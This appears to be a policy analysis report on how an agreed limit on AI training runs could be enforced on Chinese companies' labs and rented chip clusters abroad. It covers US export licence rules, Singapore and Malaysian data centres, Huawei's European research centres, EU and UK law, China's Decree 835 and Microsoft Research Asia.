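The motive with the most evidence, at least in Congress, is keeping technology from China. In November The Information reported that Microsoft might let ByteDance use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, according to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026). The House Select Committee on China asked Microsoft for a briefing and expressed concern about American companies helping China catch up. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, accused ByteDance of working "hand-in-hand with the Chinese Communist Party",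 according to the committee's press release *Moolenaar* (2026).

The administration has been less consistent. It approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba suggested changes to the conditions on some of these sales, and Nvidia passed the suggestions on to US officials, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reported that it is unclear whether the Commerce Department accepted any of the changes. An administration that allows chip sales to Chinese companies might also tolerate their labs in California, especially if the labs spent money and employed Americans.

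The evidence that American officials want the researchers is weaker. At a hearing in December 2025, Senator Pete Ricketts said that "whoever attracts the best talent" would win the AI race, along with whoever had the best chips and algorithms. He did not propose recruiting Seed's staff, and there appears to be no government programme to do so. American companies can already offer these researchers jobs without one.

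It is hard to judge how strongly Washington would want to enforce a Chinese promise, because it has never had one to enforce. It would have a reason to act if a ByteDance model trained in San Jose threatened to undermine the agreement. But officials who mainly worried about China getting the model could force ByteDance to sell the laboratory to an American company, as they did with parts of TikTok. China would then no longer be breaking even the control version of its promise, but the training could continue unless the United States accepted a limit on its own companies.

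## Alibaba, Singapore and rented computing power

Alibaba, the Hangzhou company that makes the Qwen models, has employed AI researchers in Singapore for years. It also rents Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to train its models. A Chinese promise to limit AI might therefore involve a team in one country and its chips in another. The United States decides who may have the chips, although it hosts neither them nor the team. Since November 2026 it has required a licence when a foreign data centre provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

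### Alibaba's researchers in Singapore

In 2018 Alibaba and Nanyang Technological University opened a joint research institute in Singapore. Researchers in Singapore also worked on SeaLLMs, a family of language models for Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai and other Southeast Asian languages that Alibaba's research arm, the DAMO Academy, released in 2023. This history doesn't show whether anyone in Singapore now works on Alibaba's Qwen models.

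The early SeaLLMs were made by further training Llama 2, a model Meta had published. Training the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of 10^26. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would hardly affect a team doing this kind of work, but the team would need inspectors' approval under the much stricter MIRI draft.

A newer Alibaba centre in Singapore, the AI Global Competency Center, opened in July 2025. It is meant to give 5,000 businesses and 100,000 developers access to models, computing power and ready-made datasets, according to RCR Wireless' *Alibaba Cloud expands AI infra investments in APAC* (2025). The centre has little to do with frontier research, so if it closed, Alibaba would lose cloud customers but the training of a large model would not slow.

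### Why Chinese companies rent chips abroad

US law stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but for several years seemed to let them rent access to those chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not specify whether this included a company that only rented time on someone else's chips. The Biden administration wrote a broader rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would drop the broader rule.

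Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that by November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres (*China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, The Irish Times, 2025). The companies usually leased capacity from non-Chinese owners. Chinese companies may not send private data abroad, so the work of customizing models for Chinese clients had to stay in China.

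ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented capacity abroad supplies about a fifth of China's AI computing power. The share is a third for computing power suited to training the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100 chips. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative, and in April it had put the overall share at more than a third.

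ChinaTalk calculates that three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. A researcher in Singapore could start a training run in Johor, but Singapore would have no authority over the data centre where it ran.

Alibaba and ByteDance also tried to get chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. They applied for US licences covering 1.12 million H200s, a more advanced Nvidia chip, but officials returned the applications without acting on them. That left the companies with rented centres, which China's draft Announcement 48 treats more strictly than centres they own.

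### Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in the region. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that, according to the New York Times, Megaspeed emerged in 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road created an offshore unit.

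Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through a Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing capacity in South-East Asia, according to an unnamed source quoted in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Corporate records support part of this account. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment and intellectual property to Apex in June 2024 as security for a contract, as The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) reported.

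Reuters also reviewed Megaspeed's internal documents. They record a $2.12 billion deposit from Apex for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals*. The order works out at about $3.5 million per system, which would be a plausible price for the 72-chip racks that Nvidia sells as one unit. If the systems were those racks, the 440 would contain about 32,000 chips. The documents do not show who used the computing power or whether any of the hardware went to China.

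On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on its Entity List, so they need licences for American technology and will probably not get them. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing. Alibaba's denial is about diversion, so it is consistent with Alibaba having rented chips that stayed in Malaysia.

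Renting matters more for Chinese restraint. If Alibaba trained a Qwen model this way, the work would fall outside the territorial version of the promise. The control version would cover it, but inspectors would have to trace a long chain of companies. Apex belongs to a Cayman Islands company ultimately owned by Alibaba's main holding company, which is also registered there. Apex's contract is with Megaspeed in Singapore, and the machines may belong to Megaspeed's subsidiary in Malaysia. An inspector with only the Malaysian company's customer list might never see Alibaba's name.

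### The American licence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, although the public can still comment on it. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's speed:

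TPP ≈ trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold of 12 million is therefore about 750 H100s, though ChinaTalk puts it at roughly 760. Data centres that share work count as one, so a company cannot avoid the rule by renting 700 chips at each of several linked sites.

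The rule applies to any company that has its headquarters in China or whose ultimate parent does, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It therefore covers a Chinese-owned team in Singapore. It also covers Apex, despite the Cayman Islands companies above it, because Alibaba has its headquarters in Hangzhou. The bureau had already confirmed in May that its older licence requirement for buying chips applied to overseas subsidiaries too, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). An AI agreement could use the same test, based on the parent's headquarters, to define control.

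Selling the team might not avoid the rule. It also covers customers elsewhere that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the parent in Hangzhou sold its Singapore laboratory to a local investor but kept using the laboratory's models, the data centre would probably still need a licence. China's Order 837 does not similarly cover a laboratory after it is sold.

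Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that, the bureau will decide case by case whether they may continue.

The rule has some large gaps. It does not require a licence for computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this company is probably ByteDance. Such a company could say that it used its rented chips for recommendations, and someone would have to check that it was not also training language models on them. ChinaTalk also notes that the rule does not currently cover American data centres, so a Chinese company that lost access to chips in Johor might be able to rent replacements in the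 United States.

The bureau may also lack the power to regulate renting, since Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether existing law supports every part of the rule. The bureau now says that an older rule already required licences for chips in a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. It had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, so companies that relied on that advice have reason to dispute this claim.

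### How the limit changes the importance of a rented cluster

Suppose the Singapore team rents 10,000 H100s in Johor. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If the team achieves 40 per cent of the maximum, the cluster performs

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second,

or about 3.5 × 10^23 a day. The table shows how long it would take to reach three possible limits. The last column gives the time for 760 H100s, roughly the largest cluster that a Chinese company could rent without triggering the US licence requirement.

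| Agreed limit on one training run | 10,000 H100s | 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 290 days | 10 years |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 58 days | 2 years |
| 10^24 FLOP (the MIRI draft) | 3 days | 38 days |

This cluster would matter little under a limit of 10^26 FLOP. To exceed that limit, a company would have to use the whole cluster for nearly ten months on a training run about five times the size of the largest estimated Chinese ones. Inspectors could reasonably concentrate on bigger clusters.

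If the governments instead froze training at that existing level, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the same cluster could reach the limit in two months, so a territorial promise would be easy to get around. The US rule would help, because a cluster small enough to avoid the licence requirement would need about two years to get there.

The US rule would not help much to enforce the limit in the MIRI draft, because a company could rent 760 chips without a licence and exceed that limit in less than six weeks.

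Newer chips shorten all these times. A Blackwell chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. If Apex's 440 systems did contain 32,000 of them, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days at the same rate of use. A cluster of 10,000 older chips therefore poses little risk of exceeding a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but the largest clusters that Chinese companies may already be renting pose a greater one.

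The 90-day transition also favours shorter runs. A team that began a 58-day run on 19 November 2026, at a data centre already serving Chinese companies, would finish in mid-January, a month before the centre needed a licence. A 290-day run would last until September 2027 and so depend on the bureau's approval.

Under an agreement, the United States could license the cluster of 10,000 H100s for 90 days at a time. At the speed assumed here, the cluster would perform about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time if it worked perfectly, so the United States could be fairly confident that no single licence period allowed a run of 10^26 FLOP. It would still have to make sure that the team did not continue the run elsewhere or under the next licence.

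### What Singapore will enforce

Tan See Leng, a trade minister, told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore has no legal duty to enforce export controls that another country has adopted on its own. He added that Singapore would investigate companies that used deception to evade such controls, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong kept to that position after the new US rule. The day after the rule was announced, he offered to help American officials carry out checks in Singapore. The government had done so in June 2025, when American officials inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed (The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). A week later he said that the two governments were working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". He also said that the United States had not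 provided all the information Singapore had asked for (The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

Singapore prosecutes under its own laws. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use certain servers. The police and customs also investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about server purchases. The alleged offence in cases like these is deception, which would not cover a Chinese-owned team that told its data centre exactly what it was doing and then trained a model beyond an agreed limit.

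The Strategic Goods (Control) Act, Singapore's main law on sensitive technology, governs the transfer and brokering of strategic goods and technology. Its control list follows lists agreed by groups of countries. If Singapore added model weights to its list, it could stop the team from sending them abroad. But training a model on chips already in the country is not a transfer, and Singapore has mostly relied on voluntary guidance for AI, so the government would probably need a new law to order a team to stop training.

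Singapore's United Nations Act allows the government to carry out the Security Council's binding measures through regulations. If China and the United States persuaded the Council to adopt a binding limit on AI training, Singapore could probably enforce it without a new act of parliament. A promise between only China and the United States would not allow Singapore to use the Act in this way.

Singapore would still have no authority in Johor. According to 2025 figures, Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue, but customers used only about 1 per cent of the chips there. Wong says the government knows how data centres in Singapore deploy their chips but has "no control, no visibility" over chips in other countries. To stop the team's training run at the data centre, China and the United States would have to ask Malaysia.

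### What Singapore has to gain or lose

Singapore wants Chinese companies to stay. During a visit to Beijing in November, Wong said they bring technology, add value to the economy and employ Singaporeans. He also said his priority was to secure advanced chips for Singapore's legitimate needs, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position* (2026).

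Washington can put pressure on that second interest. Singapore is one of five countries that now need US licences for advanced chips, and the bureau will consider their cooperation on enforcement when it reviews applications. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion of the rule with import restrictions and tighter controls. Singapore would lose some skilled jobs if one Chinese laboratory closed, but losing access to Nvidia's chips could hurt its universities, its banks and the government itself. If it had to choose, Singapore would probably protect its chip supply.

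Singapore has so far avoided choosing between the United States and China by letting each act for itself. American officials may inspect companies in Singapore, and when Beijing ordered Meta to give up Manus, Singapore did not object. This lets the government tell both sides that it did not act against them. It also means that neither country has seen Singapore close a business at its request.

Singapore could more easily accept a joint request from China and the United States, because it could help without taking sides. Its government might still ask why a laboratory with a Chinese parent company had to stop while an American laboratory in the same city could continue. A limit on every company would be easier to defend in parliament and less likely to deter investors.

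### Could the chip supplier enforce the promise?

The United States may be better placed than China or Singapore to stop an overseas team, because a team without chips cannot train a large model. Suppliers have sometimes acted before the law required them to. In early November, for example, US officials raised concerns about a deal between the American company Oracle and Tencent, and Oracle called it off, according to ChinaTalk. Tencent was reportedly renting 100,000 chips for five years.

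The Megaspeed case is less encouraging. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but the department did not blacklist it until November 2026, about 17 months later. The cluster in the example could have completed a 290-day run in that time. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China. A government that relaxes its rules to preserve a trade truce might do the same when a Chinese company breaks an AI limit.

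Even strict enforcement would mainly cause delay. Using a model, ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 per cent of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would put China's frontier computing power a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk expects a smaller effect on the quality of Chinese models.

The rule also serves a different purpose from a Chinese limit on AI. Washington could refuse a licence for a small, harmless project, or approve a very large training run as part of a trade deal. To enforce a Chinese promise, it would have to approve rentals for work below the agreed limit and refuse them for work above it. China might welcome that arrangement, because accepting a limit would give its companies reliable access to chips. But the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to use the controls against a competitor, and neither government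 appears to have proposed this.

### What Chinese-made chips would change

American control over chips will weaken as Chinese companies learn to train models on their own chips. According to Mint's *Alibaba creates AI chip to help China fill Nvidia void*, in August 2025 Alibaba was testing a Chinese-made chip for running finished models, which is less demanding than training them, and Chinese factories were struggling to increase production. By November 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was saying the company was training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips. DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips for its next flagship models, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report.

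Wu has a commercial reason to sound confident, because Alibaba hopes its own chips will ease investors' worries about the US restrictions. There is also evidence that Chinese developers still depended on Nvidia in 2026. In an analysis cited by ChinaTalk, former OpenAI employee Will DePue found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Chinese companies can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

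If Chinese developers do switch, enforcement will depend more on Beijing. Most of the new chips would probably be in China, where Chinese inspectors could reach them and the US licence rule would have no effect. The territorial version of the promise would then cover most of the computing power that matters, but Washington would have to trust China to enforce it. If Chinese companies installed their own chips in Johor, Beijing could also restrict exports of replacements and spare parts, much as Washington restricts Nvidia's exports.

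A company could use Chinese chips that are slower than Nvidia's. If each did useful work at half the speed of an H100, 20,000 of them would reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 58 days. This would cost more in electricity and engineering than using H100s, but a large company could probably afford it. If an agreement relied on counting American chips, the count would not include this cluster.

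## Huawei's research centres in Europe

Huawei, the Shenzhen telecoms company, designs its own AI chips, called Ascend. The United States would therefore have less power over a Huawei team abroad than over one that rents Nvidia chips. However, the US government warned in 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere may break its export rules. Stopping a Huawei team's AI work would mostly be up to the Chinese government or the host country. None of Huawei's European centres appears to train large models now. If one started, European law would give officials few ways to intervene.

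### What the centres work on

In September 2020 Huawei had 23 research centres in Europe with several thousand specialists, according to Money.pl's *Huawei chce intensyfikować współpracę z europejskimi uczelniami, w tym w Polsce*. The company does not appear to publish a current list, but recent job advertisements and papers give a partial picture.

Much of the AI work concerns chips and the systems that run on them. The Zurich centre has more than 160 experts, including over 20 in an AI group, according to a Huawei job advertisement online in August 2025. The job was to design new AI chips, including ones that use a whole wafer of silicon. Huawei also advertised for a *Principal Researcher* to work on compilers, the software that turns a model's code into instructions for a chip.

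Edinburgh comes closest to frontier-model work. Huawei's *Systems Research Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from July, describes research on the CloudMatrix clusters that Huawei builds to train and run large models. The version on Huawei's recruitment site lists distributed training, which splits one training run across many chips, as useful experience. Colleagues in China could use the results to train a larger model, even if nobody in Edinburgh trained one.

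Huawei's Munich centre does a lot of telecoms research. Huawei's *Senior Research Engineer* is a post there on AI for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The centre has also advertised for work on generative models that protect users' data (Huawei's *Research Scientist for Privacy Preserving AI*) and on the infrastructure behind large AI systems (Huawei's *Senior Researcher on Large Scale AI Infrastructure (m/f/d)*).

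Huawei opened a centre for basic mathematics and computing in Paris in October 2020, with about 30 scientists. Xinhua reported at the time that it was the company's sixth centre in France, and that the earlier ones did applied research in fields such as wireless communication, image processing and AI. ECAI's *Job Opportunities*, a list from a 2025 AI conference, included a Paris vacancy for research on AI governance. The list's jobs in language processing and in making large models follow human values were all in Shenzhen, Beijing or Shanghai.

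The evidence for London is the weakest. LabIndex's *Huawei*, an unsigned directory entry, lists London and Paris among the offices of Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's main AI research division. One researcher at the lab also works at University College London and co-wrote *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026). Language models often miss things in long texts, so the paper's method uses a fixed program to divide the text, give the model short pieces and combine its answers. It was more accurate than an earlier method, which let the model write that program itself, in 29 of 36 comparisons across four kinds of task and nine existing models, and it was up to 4.1 times faster.

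Another Huawei paper, *SINQ* (Muller, Bich and colleagues, 2025), shrinks models by storing each weight in three or four bits instead of sixteen. Rounding so coarsely causes errors, especially where a few weights are unusually large. *SINQ* spreads these errors out by giving every row and column of a table of weights its own scale. With four bits, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B shrank from 65.5 to 20.7 gigabytes. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 7.60 to 7.74, while simple rounding raised it to 8.92. The paper does not name a city, but the code is published under "huawei-csl", which matches the initials of Zurich's Computing Systems Lab.

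Neither project trained a large model, so a limit on training would not have stopped them. The MIRI draft would also restrict research on more efficient chips, which could affect the Zurich centre much more.

Huawei seems to develop its large model, Pangu, in China. The company reorganized the Pangu team in 2025 after losing ground to competitors, and later put the senior executive Richard Yu in charge of the model's direction, according to DIGITIMES. None of the European vacancies above is for pretraining, though Huawei could move staff onto that work without advertising a job.

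Outside Europe, Huawei had opened an AI centre in Kuala Lumpur by early May 2026, but it is for product demonstrations, local applications and training people, according to The Rakyat Post's *Huawei Malaysia Launches First AI Lab & Innovation Centre* (2026).

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

Of these European cities, only Paris and Munich are in the European Union. The EU's main law on AI, the AI Act, mostly regulates products. It has two exclusions for research:

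- Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models that someone develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. It does not exclude tests in real-world conditions.

Article 2(6) therefore depends on the model's purpose, while Article 2(8) also protects a company that intends to sell the model later. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as documenting how a model works and summarizing its training data, apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. A free release can count as placing a model on the market if it is part of a company's business.

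Suppose China has agreed to a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and a Chinese company's laboratory in Paris uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model solely for internal research. The laboratory's cluster performs about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day, the same as the 10,000 H100s in the Singapore example.

- After seven hours, the run passes 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model.
- After 29 days, it passes 10^25 FLOP. Above this level the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, which brings stricter duties on safety and security.
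- After 290 days, it passes China's limit.
- After 347 days, the training is complete.

The company would not have to tell French or EU officials about the run at any of these points, because the model is not on the market. If it planned to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of the run reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it would. This early notice fits awkwardly with Article 2(8), which excludes development before release. The duty to notify would also depend on the company's intentions, which officials would find hard to check.

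Experiments on the finished model would stay outside the Act. If engineers in Shenzhen used it to write software for Huawei phones, research would no longer be its only purpose, but the model would still not be on the EU market. The Act's preamble exempts purely internal use that is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue about whether writing the phone software met that test.

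The duties would clearly apply if the company built the model into an assistant and sold it in France. The Commission could then demand documents, test the model and have it withdrawn from the market. It could fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But by then the training would be over, and a copy of the weights could be in Shenzhen.

### Other powers in Europe

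EU export controls apply to sensitive technology that leaves the EU, including over a network. The EU list does not appear to cover the weights of general-purpose AI models, and it exempts basic scientific research. France can add its own controls, as it did for quantum computers in 2024. As in Singapore, adding model weights to the list would restrict sending a model abroad, but not training one. The EU has no general deemed export rule like the American one, so researchers in Paris could usually share the technology with Chinese colleagues in the same office.

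Research-security rules mainly protect European laboratories from outsiders. France, for example, requires official approval to work in certain sensitive laboratories. In May 2024 EU governments adopted a non-binding recommendation that universities and funders check the risks of foreign partnerships. Such rules could keep Huawei's staff out of a French university's laboratory, but they do not control the work Huawei does in its own laboratories.

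The EU can also refuse to fund Huawei's research. In 2023 the Commission said Huawei posed a higher risk than other suppliers of 5G equipment. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, excludes high-risk suppliers from some communications projects. Huawei says its wireless laboratory in Munich has taken part in Horizon Europe and the programme before it. Losing these grants could end a joint project on 6G, but Huawei could easily afford to train a model without them.

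Data protection law comes closest to a power to stop training. Regulators can ban the unlawful use of personal data, and the AI Act's research exclusions do not take that power away. In August 2024, after Ireland's regulator went to court, the social network X agreed to suspend its use of some European users' posts to train its Grok models. The French regulator could stop the Paris laboratory from using particular data, but the laboratory could keep training on other data.

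The Commission might also try the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which deals with companies that gain an unfair advantage in Europe from a non-EU government's support. Among other things, it could order a company to reduce its capacity or refrain from certain investments. But the Commission would have to show that subsidies to the laboratory distorted competition in the EU, which would be difficult for a model that nobody sells.

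Britain has no law on frontier AI, and its AI Security Institute relies on developers' agreement to test their models. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block acquisitions of sensitive companies or assets, including source code and algorithms. They might be able to stop Huawei's British subsidiary from handing a model's weights to its parent. The act would not apply to training the model in Edinburgh, because that would not be an acquisition. Switzerland has no general AI law. In 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and make limited changes to Swiss law.

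### China's orders against EU investigations

Even if European officials have the power to inspect a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might resist. Decree 835, a State Council regulation in force since 7 April 2026, lets China's Justice Ministry declare a foreign government's measure an unlawful extension of jurisdiction. After that, no organization or individual may carry out the measure or help to do so.

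The ministry has publicly used this power twice, both times against investigations under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation. It announced the first use on 15 May, in the case of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024, EU officials had made surprise inspections of Nuctech's offices in Poland and the Netherlands and asked for employee emails stored on servers in China. Nuctech refused, citing Chinese data law, and two EU courts rejected its requests to suspend the investigation, according to China Daily (2026). The second, announced on 19 August, concerned the online retailer JD.com, which wanted to buy the German retailer Ceconomy (Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026)).

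Both orders target demands for information held in China and leave the EU free to continue its investigations, as CMS's *State Council Decree 835* explains. The August order does not specify which demands are excessive, so a company has to guess what it may hand over. Chinese citizens and organizations can apply to the ministry for an exemption, but there is no public example of one.

EU courts have not accepted Chinese law as an excuse for withholding records. In the Nuctech case, they took the view that EU officials may demand any records that staff can open from computers in European offices, according to Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*. When a company withholds evidence, the Commission can make unfavourable assumptions about it. For example, when Chinese banks refused to provide full records of loans to paper manufacturers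 around 2010, the Commission compared the loans with higher interest rates from elsewhere and concluded that they were heavily subsidized.

Staff in Europe could face conflicting demands from Chinese and European authorities. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) argues that the Nuctech order may apply outside China, and lists limits on entering or leaving China among the possible penalties. Under the decree, China also claims authority over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with the country, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026). A Chinese manager in Munich who gave German inspectors the files they requested might not feel safe returning to China.

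Other companies might hesitate to help too. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* describes a case, published by China's Supreme People's Court in June 2026, in which a Shanghai court ordered a Singaporean shipping company to pay compensation for refusing to deliver goods because of foreign sanctions. That case involved an older Chinese law, but Decree 835 also allows injured Chinese parties to sue. A data centre with customers in China could face a similar claim if it cut off a Chinese laboratory at a European government's request.

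### Would an AI inspection meet the same order?

French inspectors could count the chips in Paris and read the cluster's usage and electricity records without asking for anything from China. For a cluster of that size, these records would probably be enough to estimate how much computation it had performed. But the inspectors might need access to servers in Shenzhen to see the code, the instructions from headquarters or any sign that the training had continued elsewhere. Demands for that material would be much like the demand to Nuctech.

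If China had promised restraint, it could allow the inspection by not issuing an order, since the decree does not ban all cooperation with foreign investigators. The Justice Ministry has to assess each foreign measure, considering among other things whether it breaks international law, whether the foreign country has a sufficient connection with the conduct, and whether the measure harms China's interests. An inspection in Paris has an obvious connection with France, and China could hardly call it a breach of international law if China had signed a treaty providing for it.

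Even without an order, the company would need official approval under the Data Security Law to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies. An AI agreement could require China to decide on requests for approval within, say, ten days. It could also copy the Commission's approach to missing evidence and let inspectors presume that a run exceeded the limit if the company refused to show its records.

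Inspecting Huawei's research centres in France would be harder if only China and the United States signed the agreement, because China would have made no commitment to France. Beijing already calls the EU's subsidy investigations protectionism, and it might suspect French inspectors of looking for Huawei's trade secrets. French law would be a problem for American inspectors, because it restricts the transfer of commercial and technical documents to foreign authorities outside official channels. China accepts foreign inspectors when it has agreed to the terms, as it has for chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

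### Would European governments enforce a Chinese promise?

European governments have security reasons to help. Britain has ordered telecoms operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and Germany has agreed with its operators to remove it in stages. Governments that distrust Huawei's network equipment would probably not want it to train an unusually capable model in secret. European governments also have an interest in a working agreement between China and the United States. They would give up little by enforcing it at present, since Huawei's European researchers do not seem to be doing the work it would forbid.

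A government that distrusts a company would still need a clear law to stop one of its training runs, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both scientific research and the freedom to run a business. The company could challenge the government in court. Closing whole centres would also eliminate skilled jobs, and some politicians still welcome Huawei. Italy's industry minister, Adolfo Urso, spoke at the company's European conference in Florence on 28 October, according to Huawei (2026).

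Responsibility within Europe is divided too. The EU is in charge of trade policy, so France could not negotiate new EU export rules with Washington by itself. National security belongs to the member states, so the Commission could not send police into a laboratory in Paris on those grounds. Both the EU and its members can act on research. EU sanctions against Huawei would need the agreement of all 27 governments. Britain and Switzerland are outside the EU and would have to make their own arrangements.

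If the EU wanted a limit on every developer, it could start by requiring companies to report all training runs above 10^25 FLOP, including runs for internal research. Officials would then know about the Paris run after a month and have more than eight months to act before it exceeded China's limit. They would still need a new power to stop it, which would mean amending the AI Act's research exclusions. European developers such as Mistral would have good reason to object.

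Beijing could act faster by giving an order to Huawei in Shenzhen. But if Huawei closed its European centres, the researchers could move to competitors, as ByteDance's could in California. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Zurich.

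## Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft Research Asia is an American-owned laboratory with its main site in Beijing, so the United States is its home state and China is its host. It opened in 1998 and so has a long record of how researchers respond when the parent company's government becomes uneasy about their work.

### A training ground for Chinese companies

Bill Gates chose Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born AI researcher, to build the laboratory. Few foreign companies did research in China at the time. Fewer than 20 multinationals had research institutes there before 1997, compared with 750 by 2005, according to Chinese commerce ministry figures cited in The Abacus, a newsletter on Asian AI.

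The laboratory's best-known result is a 2015 method for training neural networks with many layers. Four researchers added a shortcut that adds the input of each group of layers to its output, so the group only has to learn a correction to that input. Today's large language models use the same shortcut. One of the four later joined Facebook, and the other three went to Chinese start-ups.

Many colleagues took a similar path. By 2019 nearly 7,000 people had passed through the laboratory, and more than 15 of them were chief executives or technology chiefs of internet companies, according to IT之家's *微软老兵的23年，沈向洋留下了什么？* (2019). The total probably includes interns and visitors, since the laboratory had only about 200 staff in early 2024. Reuters reported in August 2026 that former staff include senior leaders at DeepSeek and SenseTime, another Chinese AI company. Others took important jobs at Alibaba,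 Baidu and Tencent, according to the New York Times report *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024).

These researchers could be useful to a new employer without taking any code with them. For two decades Microsoft helped train people who now compete with American companies, and ByteDance may be training people in California who will go on to work for Meta.

### Limits from Washington and from Microsoft

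American export controls restrict which chips and AI models Microsoft's engineers in China can use. In written answers to the Senate, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), said that the company's own controls on AI work in China went beyond what American law required. According to the company, the laboratory did not, for example, work with researchers from Chinese military institutes or collaborate in China on facial recognition or synthetic media. Microsoft also says it does no quantum computing research in China. No outside body appears to have checked these statements.

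The limits also kept researchers in China off the small Microsoft teams that had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4. The laboratory's Vancouver site has no such restriction, and two people told the New York Times that researchers there could freely use the computing power and OpenAI systems they needed. A researcher who moved from Beijing to Vancouver would therefore gain access without changing employer or citizenship. Microsoft's internal rule resembles a promise that applies only within a country's territory, because it depends on where a researcher works, whereas American deemed-export rules depend on a person's nationality.

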